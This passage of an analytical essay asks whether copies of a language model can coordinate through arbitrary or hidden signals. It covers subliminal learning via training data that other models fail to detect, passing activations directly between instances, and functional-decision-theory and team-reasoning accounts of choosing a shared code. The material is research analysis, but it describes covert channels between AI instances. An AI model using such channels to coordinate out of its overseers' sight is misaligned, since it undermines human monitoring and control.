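Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect when training all the weights, and with the plain gradient descent that Blank and colleagues had found insufficient. The studies used different models and settings, so LoRA may be necessary only in some cases.

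The result from Nief and colleagues that matters most for copies is that even after a signal has changed a model's weights, its effect can depend on an unrelated part of the context. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training. With no standing instructions, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

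### Reading the same numbers

Training changes a student's weights, so the student is no longer a copy of the model it started from, whereas B's weights stay fixed while it reads A's note. The change also takes far more material than a note contains. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

Cloud and colleagues tested whether models could identify the trait without training on the teacher's data. They put the data into a model's context and, separately, asked other language models to judge it. Hadley and Gultepe report that neither method revealed the trait. Training on a message can therefore change a copy that learns nothing from reading the same message.

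*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that the information is nevertheless in the data. With enough data, the instruction under which a copy gives the teacher's numbers the highest probability is the one the teacher had, provided that no other instruction gives exactly the same probabilities. In this sense, a copy has a function that could decode the message, but to use it, someone has to think of the right instruction and try it.

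That search is difficult. In one test, a language model repeatedly proposed instructions and saw how well each one fitted the numbers, but it never named the teacher's favourite animal in 20 runs. Hu and colleagues then replaced the instruction with a list of adjustable numbers, tuned the list to fit 10,000 examples, and asked the same model to put the result into words. With repeated checks against the data, the model named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method also worked on data that had barely changed a student's behaviour. Conversely, data can affect a student that cannot name the trait.

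### Passing activations directly

Instances can also exchange activations, the lists of numbers that a transformer computes at each layer, one for each position in its input. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, passed activations between two instances in games based on Lewis's. In one game, A reads in its prompt that a person is at a certain landmark, and B has to name the country that person is in.

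The software pauses B's forward pass after a chosen layer, replaces the activation at B's last token with the one from A's last token, and lets B continue. The models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, needed no extra training. They did almost as well as a single instance that had both prompts, and better than when A wrote B a message.

Because A and B have identical weights, B can process an activation passed from A. Both compute g(f(input)), where f is the layers up to the exchange and g is the rest. Training fitted g to the outputs of f. A's activation is one of those outputs, so B can apply g to it just as A would have.

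Another model's g works on a different arrangement of numbers, even if the two models behave identically. Suppose an engineer shuffled the order of the numbers in every activation and rearranged the weights to match. Apart from rounding, the new model would give the same probabilities as the old one for every text, so it would read A's notes exactly as a copy does. But the numbers in an activation from A would be in the wrong order for the new model. The function π_θ is all that matters for text, but the weights themselves also matter for activations passed without translation.

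Translation can make up for different weights. Ramesh and Li propose learning a single matrix for each pair of models, and *Vision Wormhole* (2026) describes several learned translators that are more elaborate. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the stored internal states of models of different sizes without training, provided the states have the same shape. In that method, however, both models process the same prompt, so the receiver already has the information in its own context.

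Identical weights also don't guarantee that a copied activation will have an effect. Velmurugan copied the activation at the answer position from one run of a model into another run with a different number in its prompt. A score of 0 means the copied activation had no influence, and 1 means the answer followed it completely. Activations copied halfway through the layers scored 0.77 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 8-billion one. Near the last layer, both models scored above 0.97.

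### From a response to knowledge

In the landmark game, B can state what it received, since it names the country. But the software takes whatever A's layers have computed, so A doesn't encode a message, select the signal or predict how B will use it. The copies end up sharing a fact without either needing to know how the other reads messages.

A has even less basis for choosing the number 87. If A can neither foresee nor describe the number's effect, it has no reason to choose the number for that effect, even if the effect is perfectly reliable.

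To know the effect, in the modest sense used from the start, A would have to predict correctly what 87 does in B's context, and its choice would have to depend on that prediction. If 87 made B more likely to leave the files alone, A would have to stop using it for "repair". A description of the effect after the fact, like the one Hu and colleagues extracted, would count only if it reached A in time to influence the note.

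An operator could give A the prediction by testing 87 on many instances in B's situation and putting the result in A's context. A could then use 87 deliberately, but so could an unrelated model given the same result. If the operator put the result in a shared statement of the kind described earlier, 87 would work like any other code with a key.

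## Functional decision theory and the choice of a code

To use the number 87 deliberately, A would need to predict its effect on B. The other arbitrary signals discussed so far have needed a prediction, a key or a tendency that both copies happen to share. Decision theory suggests another possibility. If A and B choose a code by the same procedure, A's choice may also determine B's.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

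Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, introduce their theory with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each has to cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but neither choice has any causal effect on the other. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
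|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Her act can't change what her twin does, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects. Her twin defects for the same reason, and each gets $1,000.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function wherever anything computes it. She cooperates with her twin because the two share the same reasoning, so either both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, or both defect and she gets $1,000.

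Evidential decision theory (EDT), under which an agent picks the act that would be the best news, also leads to cooperation here. EDT and FDT differ in which correlations they take into account. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent may avoid smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, since the lesion does not depend on her decision function.

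Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that matters subjunctive dependence and illustrate it with calculators. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 must both show 7336, even if they are on opposite sides of the world. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and one would still be pink if the other were green.

### What the theory offers to copies

People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but an AI system's source code or weights can be duplicated, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). In their version of the dilemma, an agent can see that its opponent has the same source code. It knows that they have the same policy, but it can learn what that policy does only by deciding how to act.

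Suppose an operator asks A and B, in identical contexts, whether they should use S1 with R1 (x for a faulty file) or S2 with R2 (o for a faulty file). If A is a CDT copy, it needs to estimate B's answer before it can choose. An FDT copy can reason that B will reach the same conclusion it does, so it can pick either code and expect to succeed. It learns B's answer by finishing its own deliberation, so it doesn't have to simulate B or predict its own output.

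MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can imagine a different policy. It can imagine its code behaving differently only on its own machine, which leaves its twin unaffected, or everywhere the code runs, which affects both. They describe FDT as a form of CDT that uses this wider, "logical" notion of causation and chooses a decision rule instead of a single act. For copies of a model, this means imagining that π_θ has a different value for a given input, not just that A's server produces different text.

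Random sampling weakens the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent can infer less about her twin's choice from her own if the agents are not deterministic. If a model answers "S1 with R1" with probability 0.7 and "S2 with R2" with probability 0.3, two independent answers agree only 58% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues model a random policy as a deterministic one that observes a source of randomness before it acts. In these terms, copies that share a random seed are exact twins, while copies with separate random numbers have different inputs.

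The argument also requires B to deliberate about the code. If B reads x as "repair" out of habit, B is not reasoning about codes, so A's conclusion does not affect the reading. Although FDT may save A from having to predict which code B will choose, A still has to know that B will consider the choice. This requires A to forecast the model's own behaviour in another context, and Zeng and colleagues found that such forecasts can describe a good response instead of the actual one.

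### Writing and reading as different inputs

In the twin dilemma, both players have the same input and the same options. In the file example, A sees that a file is faulty and writes x or o, while B sees the mark and repairs the file or leaves it alone. If A's function returns x for "faulty", any copy in A's position would also write x, but this doesn't determine how a copy would read x. The same function could return "leave" when the input is x.

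In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz raises the general problem of whether an agent can imagine FDT giving a different output for one decision problem while holding its output for another fixed. If she can't, Schwarz warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

A's two problems are writing and reading. If A holds the reading rule fixed while it compares x with o, it still has to predict what that rule is. If it lets the rule vary, it needs an account of how the rule changes with the choice of mark.

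In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described a similar problem with updateless decision theory (UDT), an earlier theory that resembles FDT. Two copies of an agent receive different numbers, 1 and 2, and each chooses between two options, here called red and green, without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. As *Functional Side Effects* explains, any reason for copy 1 to choose red is equally a reason for copy 2 to choose red, so they will probably make the same choice and get nothing.

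The first version of Dai's theory, UDT1, evaluates each output separately for the input that the agent has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an output Y on an input X as

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

Here E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its value, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. M has to include an assumption about what the algorithm does on input 2 for copy 1 to compare red with green, and the formula does not specify where that assumption comes from.

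The revised version, UDT1.1, evaluates whole functions from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

With two numbers and two options there are four such functions:

| Function | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | red | red | $0 |
| f₂ | red | green | $10 |
| f₃ | green | red | $10 |
| f₄ | green | green | $0 |

Each copy picks the best function without using its number, then applies that function to its number. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, meaning functions from observations to actions, although the examples in their paper don't require it.

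A policy for the list of files has to cover both roles. A copy that evaluates whole policies will reject the two inconsistent ones, S1 with R2 and S2 with R1. It could not rule them out by comparing marks alone.

*Functional Side Effects* objects that copy 1 has already seen its number, so it can choose only what the function returns for 1. Treating copy 2's output as under copy 1's control may be reasonable in this example but not in general, since the copies could have different goals. One reply in the comments is that the agent can choose a function before reading its input. The two sides eventually agree that "input" should mean whatever the agent has not yet processed, and that anything else it knows counts as part of its decision procedure.

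This makes the argument harder to apply to copies with different contexts. Each forward pass takes in the whole context, so a language model can't set part of it aside. By the time A considers which code to use, it has processed the forty files, while B will have processed the note instead. By the definition in that discussion, A and B then have different decision procedures despite their identical weights. The difference may not affect which policy they choose, but A would need to know that it doesn't.

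An operator could have both copies choose a policy in identical contexts before A opens any files, and then keep each copy's written choice in its context. This works if they choose the same policy.

### Breaking ties among equally good codes

Copies might not choose the same policy, because more than one policy can be best. In Dai's example, f₂ and f₃ are equally good, but if copy 1 follows f₂ and copy 2 follows f₃, both choose red and get nothing.

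For a single agent, ties are usually harmless. Doody's *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* notes that someone who is indifferent between two options may rationally take either. Flipping a coin seems a reasonable way to decide, although Doody argues that one theory of risk-averse choice often rules it out. When two codes are tied, A and B may each pick either one, but they succeed only if they pick the same one.

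With n meanings and n signals there are n! perfect codes. If A and B each pick one independently at random, B's code is equally likely to assign A's signal to any of the n meanings, so B reads it correctly with probability 1/n. The probability that they pick the same code is 1/n!. With four meanings that is 1 in 24, but B still reads one message in four correctly on average, because different codes can agree on some of the signals.

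If both copies break the tie by the same rule and get the same result, they always succeed. Now let t be the probability that their tie-breaks agree, and suppose that otherwise they pick independently at random. The probability that a message succeeds is then

t + (1 − t)/n.

With n = 4 and t = 0.5, this gives 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. Other values are:

| Meanings | Perfect codes | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 1 |
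|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.925 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1 |

In the earlier examples, a code was better than silence only if it succeeded more than 80% of the time. That requires t to be above 0.6 with two meanings, 0.73 with four and 0.78 with ten. The code was better than the plain English sentence only if it succeeded more than 99% of the time, which requires t to be above 0.98 even with two meanings.

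### When copies break ties alike

Sharing weights makes t equal to 1 if both copies compute the tie-break deterministically from the same input. A program that checks the codes in a fixed order and keeps the first of the best ones will always pick the same code. Two copies of a language model will too, unless rounding differences change the output, if they receive the same question in the same context and run at temperature zero or with the same seed.

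With ordinary sampling, agreement depends on how strongly the model leans towards one code. A leaning can help less than its size suggests. With a leaning of 0.7, copies agree only 58% of the time, equivalent to a t of 0.16. With a leaning of 0.9, they agree 82% of the time, equivalent to a t of 0.64.

The copies also need to describe the options in the same way. Suppose both follow the rule "put the signals and the meanings in alphabetical order and pair them off". A is thinking about the state of each file, so it pairs o with "faulty" and x with "sound". B is thinking about what to do, so it pairs o with "leave" and x with "repair". A marks each faulty file with an o, and B leaves it alone. The copies have the same weights and apply the same rule correctly, yet every message fails. The formula with t would not predict this, because it gives copies whose tie-breaks differ a 1/n chance of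 succeeding by luck.

A rule based on familiar associations would have paired x with "faulty", the opposite of A's alphabetical choice. So choosing a tie-breaking rule is another coordination problem. Copies may solve it without noticing if their weights lead both to the same rule, but different contexts could lead them to different rules.

Poor self-prediction does no harm if A and B both simply run the tie-break, since neither has to predict its result. But it matters when A decides whether to risk the code or write a plain sentence, because A needs an estimate of t to make that decision.

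### Partners without agreed labels

Research on training AI agents to cooperate has dealt with the same difficulty from the opposite direction. Agents that train with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, often adopt arbitrary conventions that work with the copies but fail with an agent from another training run. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a method, Other-Play, to avoid such conventions.

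In their main example, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. In self-play, an agent can learn to pull any one of the nine, and it will score 1 with its copy. An agent from another training run may have learned to pull a different one.

Other-Play trains an agent as though its partner might have different labels for options that are interchangeable. It looks for the policy π that maximises

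E_φ [ J(π, φ(π)) ],

where J is the score of the pair and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. Pulling one of the nine equal levers scores only 1/9 on average, because relabelling can turn it into any of the nine. Pulling the odd lever always scores 0.9, so the agent learns to pull that one. Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, where the colours of the cards are interchangeable, and agents from separate training runs cooperated much better with it.

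In the file example, x and o are like the nine equal levers, and the plain English sentence is like the lever worth 0.9. If the marks are interchangeable and the partners have no common way to break the tie, they should use the sentence. Copies may be able to break the tie, because they share any arbitrary convention that self-play has put into the weights. If an operator trained a model to pass notes to its own copies, the model might learn a code that copies could use and a seed variant could not. The copies would then not need FDT to settle on a code, because training would have given them one.

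In 2021, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied the problem more formally as label-free coordination, in which partners agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels for their actions and observations. They showed that Other-Play can have several optimal policies that are incompatible with each other, and that separate runs may learn different ones. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the extended method is optimal for the problem as defined. But they concluded that their definition did not capture the purpose of this research, because researchers had wanted to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

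Copies have no reason to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking if it reliably gives both the same result. However, a rule that ignores labels can't distinguish two codes that differ only in which interchangeable mark has which meaning. Copies do share some labels, such as the token numbers in their vocabulary, so "the lower-numbered mark" is the same mark for both. Sharing labels for the marks may not be enough, though. In the alphabetical example, the copies agreed on the order of the marks but still failed because they had labelled the meanings differently.

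### Team reasoning

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed another account of how people coordinate, called team reasoning. Each member of a group asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect of you?", and then does their part of the best joint plan.

The standard example in work on team reasoning is the Hi-Lo game. Two players each choose high or low. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Choosing high seems obviously right, but a player who only responds to what she expects the other to do should choose it only if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will. Both choosing low is therefore also an equilibrium. A team reasoner instead compares the pairs of choices and chooses high because both players do best if both choose it.

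In *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) describes a similar case with two copies of one person, neither of whom knows which copy it is. If both choose option 1, the original person wins a television and a stereo. If both choose option 2, he wins two televisions, which he likes less. The second outcome may also be an equilibrium, but Dai suggests that the copies can coordinate on the better one ahead of time "(or implicitly)".

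FDT and team reasoning explain differently how implicit coordination might work. In FDT, the copies reach the better result because they compute the same function. In team reasoning, each player thinks as a member of the group and has reason to expect the others to do so too, so it could also help instances of two different models. If one code is better than all the others, perhaps because its signals are shorter, either approach leads to it.

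When several codes are equally good, the conclusion "we should use one of the best codes" does not determine which one to use. Bacharach's work on how players describe their options offers a partial solution. Suppose two people have to pick the same block from nine blue ones and one red one. They can both follow the plan "take the red block" and be sure to match, but if each takes a blue block at random, they will match only one time in nine.

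Some descriptions could single out a code in the same way. If five of the forty files are faulty, the copies could use the rule "the rarer mark means the file needs repair". B could apply this by counting the marks, whether A had used x or o for the faulty files. The rule would give no answer if twenty files were faulty and the wrong answer if thirty-five were. It also works only if B thinks of it, which may depend on B's context. For example, a project note about ticking off finished files could lead B to think the rarer mark means a file is done.

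### Objections to the theory

The output of a function for a given input is a mathematical fact. If A's decision function chooses S1 with R1, then supposing that it chooses S2 with R2 is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7,000 instead of 7,336. Yet FDT requires an agent to compare the outcomes under such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason this way.

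Schwarz doubts that the usual ways of reasoning about a false mathematical statement can help. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the supposition, and anything follows from a contradiction. A could then conclude that if the function chose the other code, B would both repair the right files and repair the wrong ones. Schwarz also argues that an agent's probabilities would become incoherent, because the agent would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.

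Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT agents may also only need to answer narrower questions, such as how a prediction of their action would change if their function had a different output. These replies make it plausible that a method exists but don't supply one.

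Schwarz asks why the agent can't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is an ordinary possibility. For a language model, this could mean supposing that training had produced slightly different weights, under which the model uses the other code. Both copies would then have had those weights. But many sets of weights would lead to the other code, and some would also change how the model does the rest of the task. A would still need a way to decide which ones to consider.

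Critics also object to what FDT recommends. Schwarz says that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay, but FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a similar example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent can take a box that she can see contains a bomb, or pay $100 to take an empty one. A very reliable predictor would have left the bomb out if it had expected her to take the first box. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb, even though she knows it will kill her.

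A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that such situations are logically impossible if the predictor is perfect and unlikely if it is nearly perfect. Schwarz answers that the situations can occur because his examples all allow for mistakes. He would judge a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose.

These disputes matter less for the choice of a code than for the blackmail and bomb cases, where following the best policy leaves the agent worse off in her actual situation. A and B receive the same payoff, and once each expects the other to use a certain code, using it is also rational under CDT. Schwarz points out that CDT agents will cooperate in the twin dilemma if each cares about the other's prison sentence as much as her own. Copies that share a goal are already in that position, but they still have to choose between the two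 codes.

### Whether two systems compute the same function

MacAskill's objection most relevant to copies is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process implements. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If people in that country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the two machines may be doing the same arithmetic. Whether they run the same algorithm then seems to depend on how people interpret the display. In FDT, what an agent should do can depend on whether two processes run the same algorithm.

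One possible reply is that the calculators count as equivalent because anyone who knows the rule for the signs can work out one display from the other. But this reply needs some limit on which translation rules are allowed, because a complicated enough rule could match the outputs of almost any two machines.

MacAskill also objects that FDT makes the rational choice depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. For models, this could mean that after a tiny amount of fine-tuning, A no longer settles B's choice and the two choices are merely correlated. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for weaker dependence when one system represents another imperfectly, which t could express for codes. If a fine-tuned B still breaks ties as A does 95% of the time and otherwise picks at random, a message with two possible meanings succeeds 97.5% of the time.

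A and B have identical weights, so both compute π_θ, but this doesn't settle MacAskill's question. π_θ covers every possible input, and applying FDT requires knowing whether choosing a mark and interpreting one are parts of the same decision. They can be described as two uses of one choice of code or as separate outputs of the same network, and A's choice of mark determines how B reads it only under the first description.

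*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes subjunctive dependence as a relation between implementations of the same function, which give the same result even in hypothetical cases. A and B must get the same result when they choose a code, from which A can then derive a mark and B a reading. If an operator has both copies answer the same question about codes in writing, anyone can check whether each copy makes this intermediate choice and whether the choices match.

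There may be no such result in a copy that simply writes or reads a note. Training could have given the model one habit for writing marks and an unrelated habit for reading them. Velmurugan found a weak correlation between a model's associations in the two directions, which is consistent with this. If A and B work this way, neither makes a choice of code that could determine the other's.
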